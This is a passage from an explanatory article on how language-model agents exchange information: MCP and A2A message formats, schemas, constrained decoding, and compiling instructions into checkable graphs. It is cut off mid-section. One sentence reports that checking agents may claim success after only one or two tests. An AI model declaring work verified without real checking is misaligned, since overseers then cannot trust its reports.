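# How language-model agents exchange information: typed messages, shared representations and whether the meaning survives

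## How agents exchange information, and what it means for them to understand each other

Language-model agents are AI programs that can divide a task by sending each other instructions, facts, code and results. In a software project, one agent may plan, several may write code and another may run the tests. In a shop, one agent may answer customers while another looks up their orders. Their messages can be ordinary prose, records with fixed fields, or programs. A message in any of these forms can arrive intact and pass every automatic check but still lead the receiving agent to do the wrong work.

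### What an agent is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it in tokens, each a word or part of a word. On its own it only produces text. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and explains the loop in *How coding agents work*. The model's input lists the available tools, such as one that looks up the weather. To use a tool, the model writes a short request in an agreed notation. The harness, ordinary software around the model, finds the request in the text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished. Most agents also start with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see.

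Models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the harness stores the conversation and resends all of it each time. At any step, an agent can draw only on what the model learned in training and on its context, the text in its current input. If two agents settled a question yesterday, neither has the answer today unless the harness includes it in that agent's context.

### Why developers split the work

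A model's context is limited in size, and its answers can get worse as the context fills with irrelevant material. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a support agent that must diagnose a technical fault and check an order. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context. A separate lookup agent can read that history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The guide names two other situations in which several agents consistently do better than one. Agents can search different parts of a large field in parallel, which improves thoroughness more than speed. They can also specialise, which helps because a single agent with more than 40 tools often confuses similar operations on different platforms. Separate agents also let developers restrict what each one can do. In an example from Anthropic's developer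 documentation, a reviewing agent gets tools for reading and searching files but none for changing them.

Anthropic found that systems of several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent does for an equivalent task. Some teams spent months building such systems, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked as well. Anthropic's guide compares dividing a project by role (planner, implementer, tester and reviewer) to a game of telephone, and in one experiment the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a split only where the next stage needs different instructions, tools or policy.

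### What passes between agents

In a handoff, one agent passes a task or information to another. Most commonly, an orchestrator agent splits a task and writes a brief for each of its subagents. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by Willison, say each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

How much else the receiver gets depends on the harness. With Anthropic's development kit, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and one string of text from the orchestrator, so it lacks any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions that the orchestrator leaves out. Only the subagent's final message comes back, and the orchestrator may condense it before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a default in which the new agent takes over the conversation and sees its whole history, unless the developer filters it. The new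 agent then has to work out which earlier remarks still apply. The developer can also make the first agent fill in a set field, such as the reason for escalating a complaint.

Different kinds of content in a handoff also go wrong in different ways. An agent can misread an instruction as asking for a different task. A fact can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. A summary can omit a constraint, such as a spending limit, with no sign that anything is missing. Code can call a function that another agent has since renamed. An agent can report success after only one or two tests, which Anthropic describes as the most significant failure of agents that check other agents' work.

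Agents also communicate without writing to each other. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on one codebase, and they produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The dozens of agents that wrote Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at first lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after the project moved to a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements, from which each agent could choose what to prove next.

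### Delivery, form and meaning

For one agent to act properly on another's message, the message has to arrive complete and in order, it has to have the form both sides agreed on, and the receiver has to take it as the sender meant it. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, call these the communication, syntactic and semantic layers, and illustrate the last with the request "Book a flight to Springfield." A human travel agent would ask whether the customer wants Illinois or Massachusetts. A network can deliver the sentence perfectly and a parser can find the destination in it, but neither step settles which Springfield the customer meant.

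Ordinary software catches most errors in how messages are delivered and formatted. A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a lost message, and a validator, which checks messages against an agreed format, rejects one with a missing field. These checks don't detect when the receiving agent interprets a message differently from the sender. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a policy agent that instructs another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent counts any concern as high risk and the second counts only severe ones, the second leaves genuine threats unflagged, and both act as though they were enforcing the same policy.

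A message doesn't always need correct form to be understood, either. A language model can often understand a record with a missing bracket, just as a person can understand a letter with a spelling mistake. This is one reason people disagree about how much formal structure agents' messages need.

A protocol is a set of agreed rules for exchanging messages. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual computer science definition, in which these rules fix the format, sequence and meaning of messages. But most of the 18 agent protocols that Yuan and colleagues surveyed specify format and sequence much more fully than meaning.

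### Schemas, types, trees and intermediate representations

Four devices for giving messages a definite structure recur throughout the subject.

A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a string of characters, or a list. JSON Schema's *Type-specific Keywords* gives the example of a field of type "number", which accepts 42 but rejects "42" because the quotation marks make it a string.

A schema describes the fields that a message must have and the type of value each may hold, in a form that software can check. JSON, the most common notation for such messages, writes data as labelled values. JSON Schema, which Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, define as a format for describing the structure of JSON data, would describe a simple order like this:

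```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"task":     {"type": "string"},
                "deadline": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["task", "deadline"]}
```

A message that software can check in this way before the receiver acts on it is a typed message.

An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows the structure of a program or an instruction, with one node for each construct. The statement `total = price * 2 + tax` becomes:

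```
assign
├── total
└── add
    ├── multiply
    │   ├── price
    │   └── 2
    └── tax
```

The tree shows that the multiplication comes before the addition, which a reader of the original line has to know from the rules of arithmetic.

An intermediate representation (IR) is a common form into which software translates different sources, so that other systems need to handle only one. Versions of the same statement in Python, C and Rust could all become:

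```
t1    = multiply price, 2
total = add t1, tax
```

One program can then check or run all three. But neither the tree nor these two lines show whether `tax` is an amount of money or a percentage. If the agent that wrote the statement meant an amount and the agent that supplies the value sends a percentage, the program still runs but gives the wrong total.

### A worked example: the deadline

Suppose that an agent which takes orders sends this message to an agent which runs a warehouse:

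```
{"task":"ship","deadline":"03/04/2027"}
```

The message arrives and satisfies the schema for orders, since both fields are present and both hold strings. But a receiver that follows American usage will read the date as March 4, and one that follows the usage of most of Europe will read it as April 3, 30 days later. *Date formats*, advice from the web standards body W3C, warns of this confusion among human readers.

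General skill with dates does not help the warehouse agent much, because it has to find the one reading of an ambiguous date that the order depends on. By contrast, the grading rules for *DateAugBench*, the test in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), list every valid reading and accept any of them.

A stricter type removes this ambiguity. JSON has no date type, so dates are sent as strings, but the author of a schema can add `"format": "date"`, which means year, month and day in that order. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* recommends the same order because readers everywhere will understand it. However, JSON Schema's documentation explains that the format is only an annotation by default and doesn't affect validation. If a developer turns on the check, the validator rejects 03/04/2027, and the order agent has to write either 2027-04-03 or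 2027-03-04.

That leaves the decision to the sender, which helps only if the sender knows the answer. An order agent that copied 03/04/2027 from a customer's email may guess which number is the month, and the warehouse then receives a precise date with no sign that it was a guess.

Suppose the order agent sends the correct date, 2027-04-03. The warehouse agent still has to work out whether the parcel must be dispatched or delivered by that day. If parcels spend five days in transit, dispatch on 3 April means arrival on 8 April, whereas arrival by 3 April requires dispatch by 29 March. The date type allows both readings because it constrains the value in the field but doesn't specify which event the value refers to.

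This problem arose in commerce long before it arose with language models. In GS1's *Purchase order message* (2016), a standard for electronic orders between companies, every date carries a mandatory code for its function and another for its format. "Ship not later than" and "Delivery date/time, latest" have different codes, as do "Cancel if not shipped by this date" and "Cancel if not delivered by this date". The entry `DTM+63:200210181430:203'` sets the latest delivery at 2:30 pm on 18 October 2002, where 63 is the function code and 203 is the format code. Another function code marks when the supplier must have the goods ready for a buyer who collects them.

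So a type can also distinguish dispatch from arrival, provided that somebody foresaw the distinction and gave it a field or a code. But the code cannot make both parties attach the same duty to it. One warehouse may count goods as delivered when the lorry reaches the gate, while another does so only when somebody signs for them.

### Understanding as behaviour

In the deadline example, the order agent's own task requires the goods to reach the customer by 3 April. Semantic alignment means that the receiver takes a message to require what the sender meant by it. Nobody can observe this directly, so the working definition is that the receiver's action meets the sender's requirement.

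One successful action is weak evidence that an agent understood a message. Suppose the sender had only needed the goods to be dispatched by 3 April, but the warehouse agent thought they had to arrive by then. The agent would send them early, which would meet the requirement and hide the misreading. An agent can also understand a task correctly but fail because it lacks the ability to carry it out.

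Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, measured whether a model understands a task separately from whether it can do it. They distinguish the task the sender intends, the message, the task the receiver reconstructs from it, and the action that follows. They gave 6,629 factual questions to five open-weight models. Each model answered the question in one run and, in separate runs, identified the task by choosing between a description of the intended task, a description of a similar one, and "none of these". In 56.4% of all question-model pairs, the model identified the task correctly but failed to answer the question. Among the pairs in which the model misidentified the task, 32% still passed the answer check. Short trivia questions are very different from the briefs that agents write for each other, so the percentages may not carry over. But the results do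 show that someone who scores only final answers can miss misreadings and can mistake a lack of ability for a failure of communication.

Testers can address this by checking more than one case and allowing for the agent's ability. To find out how the warehouse agent interprets "deadline", a tester can send it the same order with transit times of one, five and ten days. The agent is treating the date as an arrival date if it plans earlier dispatch for longer transit times, but not if dispatch stays at 3 April.

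Checking whether a reply uses similar wording to the order would be a poor substitute for such a test. The reply "Understood, will ship by 3 April" fits both readings of the order, so it doesn't show which one the agent took. An agent that replies only with the calendar entry "dispatch 29 March" has understood the order, even though it repeats none of the sender's words.

Similar internal states are no better as a test of understanding. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that two agents do not need identical internal representations, only responses that seldom diverge when both face the same observable events. Models from different developers may represent a deadline differently internally and still schedule the same lorry. Even copies of one model can come to respond differently if they receive further training, different system prompts or separate updates.

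### Five views on how to secure it

Supporters of typed messages want common protocols and machine-checked fields, so that software can stop a faulty message before anyone acts on it. A more radical proposal is to replace prose with programs and syntax trees, which a computer can check, transform and run. Advocates of plain language argue that capable models do best when they explain things to each other in ordinary sentences, and that rigid formats do more harm than good. Others would build shared meaning into the protocol, with rules for asking what a term covers, confirming the answer and testing whether both agents apply it the same way. Still others would keep shared facts in ordinary software, such as a database or a code repository, so that agents consult one record and depend less on each other's summaries.

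## The case for typed messages and common protocols

Supporters of typed messages think agents should cooperate the way ordinary software does. A browser can load a page from almost any web server, and a shop's checkout can charge a card through a bank's computers, even though their programmers have never met. Both sides build to an interface, a published description of the requests a program accepts and the replies it returns. Supporters want each agent to declare what it accepts in the same way, field by field.

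A common format can also reduce the number of adapters, which are pieces of code that translate between the formats of two systems. If each of n systems has its own format and every pair has to exchange messages, developers must write an adapter for each pair, or n(n−1)/2 in all. With a common format, each system needs only one adapter, between its own format and the common one, so the total is n. A hundred systems need 4,950 adapters without a common format and 100 with one, and the next system to join would need up to 100 new adapters instead of one. *Understanding A2A*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes teams that spend weeks on this "glue code" instead of on anything new.

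The first formula gives an upper limit, because few organisations need every agent to talk to every other. If each agent talks to only two others, there are n pairs and the common form saves nothing. The formula also counts only the work of translating between formats, not of agreeing on what the fields mean.

### A tool call under MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's harness that talks to the server. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as an example.

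The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a description of each tool, which for the weather service amounts to this:

```
tool     get_weather_data
input    location      string    "City name or zip code"
output   temperature   number    "Temperature in celsius"
         conditions    string    "Weather conditions description"
         humidity      number    "Humidity percentage"
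```

Software can check the types in the third column. The quoted phrases are free text for the model to read.

The harness puts the list in the model's context. If the model chooses this tool, it writes the arguments, and the client sends them in a `tools/call` request:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather_data",
            "arguments": {"location": "Springfield"}}}
```

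The full request also carries an identifier, the protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities. The server must validate the arguments. "Springfield" passes because it is a string, although it doesn't settle which Springfield the user meant. The number 62701, a zip code in Springfield, Illinois, identifies the city but would fail unless the model put it in quotation marks.

The server then runs the tool and returns a temperature of 22.5, the words "Partly cloudy" and a humidity of 65. MCP requires the server's result to match the declared output types and recommends that the client check that it does. Finally, the client adds the result to the model's context.

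Only the free-text description gives the unit of temperature. A faulty server that measured 72 degrees Fahrenheit and returned the number 72 would pass the check, and the agent could reasonably report 72 degrees Celsius. The specification also has a simpler weather tool with no output schema, which returns a short text containing "72°F". Software can't check that text, but the unit stays next to the number. A schema with a separate `unit` field that accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" could have both advantages.

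Errors also have a defined format. A request for a tool that doesn't exist returns an error code, and a model is less likely to be able to correct this kind of error. If an argument has an unsuitable value, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation marked as an error. The client should pass this explanation to the model, which can then correct the argument and try again. A server that lacks some information can reply `input_required` with a schema for the answer, and the client then repeats the call with the answer included.

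Under earlier versions of MCP, client and server agreed on a protocol version when they connected, and the server could keep a session open between requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, each request since July carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model supplies in later calls. The protocol treats this identifier as an ordinary string, so a model that confuses two of the same customer's baskets will send a valid request that puts the goods in the wrong one.

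### A delegated task under A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work to another agent, which may belong to a different company and run on different software. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats the other agent as opaque, meaning the client can't see its memory, tools or plans. That agent may use MCP to reach the tools it needs. Ghumare's (2026) developer's guide to version 1.0, *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four kinds of object: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which holds a result.

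Suppose the order agent from the deadline example wants to delegate a shipment to another company's warehouse agent. Its harness first fetches the warehouse agent's card, a JSON file at the fixed address `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Typed fields on the card give the web addresses where the warehouse agent accepts requests, the protocol version at each one, and the kinds of file it can handle. The card also lists the agent's skills, but describes them in free text, with tags and sample requests. An agent choosing between several warehouses decides largely from this text, and Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy.

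The order agent then sends a message:

```
{"message": {
   "messageId": "m-17",
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Ship order 118. Deadline: 3 April 2027."}]}}
```

The identifier must be a string, and the role must be one of the values in the specification's list. Each part must contain exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Software can check these requirements, but the whole task is described in one free-text sentence, which still leaves it unclear whether the date is for dispatch or arrival.

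The warehouse agent can answer directly or create a task, which has an identifier and a state. The specification defines nine states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| submitted, working | The agent has accepted the task or is carrying it out |
| input required, authorisation required | The agent has paused until the client supplies something |
| completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task is over and accepts no more messages |
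| unspecified | The state is unknown |

If the warehouse agent notices the ambiguity, it can set the state to "input required" and ask which event the deadline refers to. In the specification's example, an agent that receives "Book me a flight" asks where the customer wants to fly from and to. The protocol provides a standard way to ask, but the model has to notice that it needs to.

When the warehouse agent finishes the work, it sets the state to "completed" and returns its results as artifacts. Software can use the message to check that "completed" is a permitted value, but not whether a lorry has left the warehouse.

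A2A can carry more precise content if both sides want it. A message can include structured data, and developers can publish extensions that define typed fields, such as a customer's latitude and longitude. Two companies could write an extension that gives dispatch and delivery dates separate fields, much as GS1's purchase orders give them separate codes. But A2A doesn't require this. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of support tickets and attaches a schema for the reply. The agent returns the list as JSON inside a text field. Checking the A2A format confirms only that the field contains a valid string, so the client has to parse the string and check it against the schema itself.

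Sander and colleagues found that all the agent-to-agent protocols in their sample have hybrid payloads, which can carry both free text and structured data.

### How constrained decoding works

A validator checks a message after a model writes it. With constrained decoding, software restricts the model while it writes, so it can't produce text that breaks the schema. MCP and A2A don't depend on constrained decoding, but many developers use it to make models fill in typed fields.

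A schema might define an object with one required field, `urgent`, which must be true or false. If we ignore spaces, the only valid outputs are `{"urgent":true}` and `{"urgent":false}`.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding adds a step before the choice. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and masks the rest by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. With a simplified vocabulary, the process runs as follows:

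| Text so far | Tokens still allowed | Some masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{"` | `Sure`, `[` |
| `{"` | `urgent` | `deadline`, `priority` |
| `{"urgent` | `":` | `ly` |
| `{"urgent":` | `true`, `false` | `unclear`, `1` |
| `{"urgent":true` | `}` | `,` |
| `{"urgent":true}` | the token that ends the output | all others |

The finished text must parse because the software allows a token only if some valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. It also lets the model stop only when the text is itself a valid output. This guarantee depends on the model reaching the end. If the harness cuts the model off at a length limit after `{"urgent":`, the output is a fragment that no JSON parser will accept.

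The software has to track more when schemas are larger. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so it keeps a stack of open brackets and allows a closing bracket only if it matches the most recent one. Some rules, such as a ban on repeated items in a list, take a lot of computation to enforce token by token, and developers often leave those to a validator that runs after the message is generated.

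The mask can also hide a model's doubt. Suppose that the customer's email doesn't mention urgency, and that after `{"urgent":` the model gives `unclear` a probability of 0.70, `true` 0.20 and `false` 0.10. The software masks `unclear` and divides each remaining probability by their total:

```
true:   0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.67
false:  0.10 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.33
```

The model will probably write `true`, and the receiver will get a valid message with no sign that the sender was unsure. The schema's author can prevent this by allowing a third value, such as `null`, when the answer is unknown.

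### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

A common form saves work only if many systems adopt it, and companies may hesitate to depend on a protocol that a competitor controls. Both protocols began at AI companies but now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents this neutral governance as protection against dependence on a single vendor.

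Most of the adoption figures come from the projects themselves. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion total downloads. These numbers show wide interest, but they overstate the number of users, since automated systems can download the same library every time they test a program. Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, gives a figure in the same announcement that is closer to a measure of use. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

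The A2A project says more than 150 organisations support its protocol. Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft Azure have built the protocol into their agent platforms, and the project says supply chains and financial services use it in production. The project doesn't say how many tasks agents delegate through the protocol, and a large company's support may mean anything from a public endorsement to heavy daily use.

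MCP connects agents to tools and A2A connects agents to each other, so they don't compete directly. Sander and colleagues compared nine actively maintained protocols and found that many overlap in what they do and can't work with one another. They doubt that any single protocol will win, and expect several to coexist in layers. They cite earlier work by Marro and colleagues, who argue that a protocol can't fully achieve three aims at once: carrying many kinds of message, keeping costs low, and being easy for any agent to adopt.

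Having several protocols weakens the argument that a common format reduces the number of adapters, but doesn't refute it. If nine protocols all served the same purpose, developers would need at most 36 bridges between them, while a hundred systems with no common format could need 4,950 adapters.

### When the form itself changes

A protocol also has to remain common over time. A2A's version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, changed the form of its most basic objects. In version 0.3, a field called `kind` identified the type of each part of a message. Version 1.0 removed that field, and a program now identifies a part by which member is present. The names of task states changed as well:

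```
                0.3                                1.0
text part       {"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}  {"text": "Hello"}
file part       {"kind": "file", "file": {...}}    {"url": "...", ...}
finished task   "completed"                        "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"
```

The designers wanted to remove a redundant label and bring the JSON form closer to Protocol Buffers, the notation they use to define the protocol. But old and new programs can now misread each other, as the sample code in A2A Protocol's summary of the changes shows. An old program that looks for `kind` won't find it in a new message and may treat the message as empty. If it is waiting for the state "completed", it won't recognise `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and may wait forever for a task that has already finished.

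In the other direction, a new program reading an old message looks for a member called `text`, which old text parts also have, so it reads them correctly. But an old file part keeps its link inside a member called `file`, where the new program doesn't look. The two programs could therefore exchange text successfully and lose every attachment. Such a loss is easier to miss because the specification advises programs to ignore fields they don't recognise, so that later versions can add new ones.

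A2A has safeguards against this. Clients using version 1.0 must state the version with every request, and servers assume 0.3 if it is missing. A server that doesn't support the requested version must return an error. An agent card can also offer the same agent under both versions. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, another post on Google's developer forum, tested how well the official Python libraries handle the change. It paired clients and servers from both versions in six combinations, some with the new server's compatibility mode on. Only the combination of an old client and a new server in its default mode failed. The agent's web address had moved to a different place on the card, so the old client's validator reported a missing field and the client stopped before sending any message.

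This result favours strict types, because the validator raised an immediate, specific error where the message might otherwise have been misread. The silent failures are more likely in programs whose developers wrote their own parsers and skipped the checks. Even so, someone has to repair each connection that breaks. Compatibility mode is off by default, so if a team upgrades its server without changing that setting, its older clients can no longer connect.

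Libraries also upgrade at different times. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification, according to the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's version 1.0 guide, *A2A v1.0*. Quarkus reports that the Java library's developers deliberately dropped support for 0.3 in their first test release of 1.0. Some services also differ in their setup. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes separate addresses for the two versions and a new location for the version 1.0 card, while Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is a "trimmed version" of the standard one.

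In the programme for AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, two of the maintainers defend the break as unavoidable on the way to a durable standard, and say that separate version numbers for each address let users migrate gradually. MCP's July version also broke with its predecessor. To make future changes easier to plan for, MCP's maintainers adopted a rule that a feature must normally remain available for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

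### What a valid message guarantees

The agent in the A2A compatibility test was a few lines of code that returned "Hello from A2A Agent" to every message. The client asked it what role agent protocols would play in an economy of agents, the agent returned its greeting, and the author counted the exchange as a success. That was reasonable in a test of whether two versions could exchange messages, but it also shows that a reply can follow every rule of the protocol without answering the question.

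A schema checks only the form of a message, so a message can match its schema and still be false. Protocol rules reflect this limit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but its specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

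## The case for exchanging programs and syntax trees

A message can satisfy every rule of A2A and still state the task in one free-text sentence that the receiver has to interpret. Some researchers therefore want agents to exchange the instruction as a structure with defined execution rules. Compilers already work this way. A compiler translates source code once into a form that computers can run. Every computer that runs it follows the same rules for what an `if` does and which step comes next, so running it doesn't require interpreting what the programmer meant.

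Each agent that receives an instruction in prose has to interpret it for itself, and may interpret it again at every step, so long instructions give it many chances to go wrong. In *COVENANT*, Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026) gave an agent built on the model GLM-5.1 written workflows with different numbers of successive decisions, with 20 cases for each number. The agent took every branch correctly in 80% of the cases with two decisions, but only 25% of those with ten.

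A structure also gives ordinary software more to check. A validator can confirm that a field called `task` holds a string, but a program that analyses a graph can confirm that every path through the task produces a result. Software can compare the syntax trees of two agents' code to find a function that only one of them has renamed.

### From a sentence to a graph

Suppose that a shop's orchestrator sends an agent the instruction "Refund if under 50 dollars, otherwise ask a manager." Its syntax tree looks like this:

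```
branch
├── condition: less than
│   ├── amount
│   └── 50
├── if true:  refund
└── if false: ask manager
```

The tree shows which action goes with which answer. It doesn't show where the amount comes from or what the agent should return at the end. A control-flow graph can add this. Its nodes are steps and decisions, and its arrows show which node may follow which. In a typed control-flow graph, each node also declares the values it reads and writes, and each value has a type. Here is the refund instruction in a simplified version of the notation that Wang and colleagues use:

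```
inputs   order_id : string
         amount   : US dollars
result   outcome  : "refunded" or "sent to manager"

start                                           → check
check    is amount < 50?   reads amount         true  → refund

false → ask
refund   issue refund      reads order_id, amount
                           writes outcome       → end
ask      ask manager       reads order_id, amount
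                           writes outcome       → end
end      return outcome
```

A program that runs this graph sends a request for $30 to `refund` and one for $80 to `ask`. A request for exactly $50 also goes to the manager, because 50 is not less than 50.

Writing the graph reveals that the sentence leaves out what happens if the manager agrees. One agent reading the sentence might pay the refund on approval, and another might leave the payment to the manager. This graph ends once the question has gone to the manager, so every receiver stops there. If the shop wants approval to trigger a refund, the author has to add a second decision and another arrow.

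### What a checker finds

A checker examines the graph before any agent acts on it. Suppose the translation leaves out "otherwise ask a manager". In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the false branch is optional because many instructions have no "otherwise". If it is missing, execution continues to the next node, so an $80 request would reach the end with no refund and no question to a manager. The checker can catch this by following the values along each path, because `end` returns `outcome` but no step on the false path has written it. If `end` returned nothing, the checker would miss the omission.

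The same method finds an undeclared input. If the graph declares `order_id` but not `amount`, and no earlier step looks up the amount, `check` reads a value that doesn't exist. An agent working from prose might guess the amount, such as by using the price of the whole order when the customer is returning one item.

A type check compares what one step supplies with what the next one needs. Suppose the shop's database stores amounts as text. Many programming languages compare text character by character, which puts "100" before "50" because 1 comes before 5. An agent's program that compared the two as text would pay a $100 refund without asking anyone. If the types are declared, the checker reports that `check` needs an amount in dollars but received a string.

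Other mistakes still produce a valid graph. A translator could write 500 for 50, swap the two branches, or turn "under 50" into "50 or less". Each version has complete paths, declared inputs and matching types.

### COVENANT: software that follows the graph

Wang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built COVENANT, which turns written workflows, such as a shop's returns policy, into graphs of this kind before the agent starts work. Layout rules split the document at headings, numbered steps and paragraph breaks. A language model labels each piece's role and extracts its actions and conditions in a form that a fixed grammar allows. Ordinary code then assembles the results into a syntax tree and converts the tree into a control-flow graph, a step that compiler writers call lowering.

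A controller in the harness tracks the agent's current node in the graph. It shows the agent only that node's task, with the relevant history and the format for the answer. The controller then checks the answer against the node's requirements, partly with fixed rules and partly with another call to a language model. If the answer passes, the controller records the result and moves on. Otherwise, it sends the agent the reason for the failure and stays at the same node. After too many failures, it halts the workflow. This check protects the controller's records, but it doesn't always prevent unwanted effects outside the workflow. For example, rejecting an answer doesn't reverse a refund that a tool issued before the check ran.

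The researchers ran 120 cases from three existing benchmarks on 25 combinations of five agent designs and five models, each with and without COVENANT. The success rate rose in every combination, and from 43.2% to 73.1% overall. The best combination solved 100 cases with COVENANT and 60 without it. A smaller test on 85 cases, with one agent and one model, separates the parts of the system:

| Configuration | Cases solved |
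|---|---|
| Agent alone | 34 |
| Controller lists the permitted actions and the agent chooses | 36 |
| Controller follows the graph | 60 |
| Controller follows the graph and checks each answer | 63 |

Most of the gain came from having software, rather than the model, choose the next step. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of the program. Across all 120 cases, the extra checks slightly lowered the score. The software that connected COVENANT to the benchmarks also normalised arguments and repaired faulty proposals, which may account for some of the overall gain. COVENANT made 26% more model calls and took about two and a half times as long per case.

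COVENANT did worse than the unaided agents on airline bookings, where the success rate fell by 4 points. One task required the agent to cancel every single-passenger reservation that met certain conditions. COVENANT's grammar has sequences, steps and branches but no loops, and the agent often cancelled one reservation and stopped. Results for this task got worse in 24 of the 25 combinations. COVENANT's automatic audit had rejected all 600 graphs that the researchers damaged on purpose and accepted all 120 others, including the one for this task. The audit was very good at detecting malformed graphs, but a well-formed graph could still fail to convey that the agent had to cancel every matching reservation.

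### SIGIL: linking each step to its source

One way to find such losses is to record which words of the source each step carries out. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are reusable written procedures that developers give to agents. Its compiler uses a language model to list the skill's requirements, along with where each appears in the text, what its conditions are, and whether it is required, optional or prohibited. The model then expresses them in an intermediate representation with 13 basic operations. For example, `SELECT` has a model choose among fixed alternatives, `OBSERVE` gets a value from outside, `ACT` changes something in the world, and `BRANCH` picks the next step.

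A complete program in this representation has six parts, A = ⟨I, E, C, K, B, P⟩. I holds the instructions, E the control flow between them, and C the typed values that pass from one to another. K holds background knowledge for particular steps, and B the connections to real tools. P links each requirement to its source text and to whatever realises it. For the refund instruction, P might contain:

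| Source text | Realised by |
|---|---|
| "if under 50 dollars" | `BRANCH` on amount < 50 |
| "refund" | `ACT` on the true branch: issue the refund |
| "otherwise ask a manager" | `ACT` on the false branch: send the question |

The compiler can report any listed requirement that has no step. If the model never listed a requirement, P has no row to check, so SIGIL also has a model check the list against the source for omissions. Once the program passes the checks, fixed rules turn it into a harness without using a model again.

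The harness still calls models for judgements that can't be written as rules. A skill for US health-privacy law requires an agent to confirm that a suitable agreement is in place before it sends patient data to another company. In SIGIL's version, a model judges whether the text contains patient data, and the harness then looks up the agreement's status and permits the transfer only if the agreement is valid. Text that the model identifies as containing patient data can't bypass this check, but if the model misses patient data, the harness will treat the text as containing none.

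Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 public skills, mostly for regulatory and clinical work, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. Agents that read the original text satisfied between 26.2% and 54.0% of the applicable requirements on average, depending on the model. With compiled harnesses, the range was 96.4% to 100%. GPT-5 scored each run against a list of requirements that experts had reviewed, with access to the structure of the harness as well as the record of the run. The researchers chose skills in which following the procedure is part of doing the task correctly, which favours a compiler.

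On SkillsBench, a more general benchmark of 87 tasks, the share of automatic checks that agents passed rose by 20.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 35.7 for the much older GPT-4o, but by only 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Three of the four models also used 21–45% fewer tokens on the compliance skills, not counting compilation. The small Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled its token use because it completed steps it had previously skipped.

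As compilers, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 preserved every requirement on the experts' lists, and GPT-5.6-Sol preserved 97.5%. However, even Opus turned only 83.7% of the requirements into program structure. The rest stayed in the harness as written instructions, which the runtime model still had to interpret.

### Messages as graph operations

COVENANT and SIGIL compile standing instructions that people wrote, and neither study tests messages between agents. Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, do, for agents that diagnose faults in industrial machines. Their agents share a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Each message is an operation on that graph:

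```
REQUEST TRAVERSE FROM {Fault:bearing_wear_B4521}
        VIA {addressed_by} DEPTH 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

The receiver starts at the node for wear in this particular bearing, follows the links labelled `addressed_by` for one step, and returns the repair procedures it reaches. The rule for any such search is short. If S₀ is the set of starting nodes, then each further step adds every node that a permitted link connects to the current set:

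```
S(k+1) = S(k) ∪ {nodes linked to S(k) by a permitted link}
```

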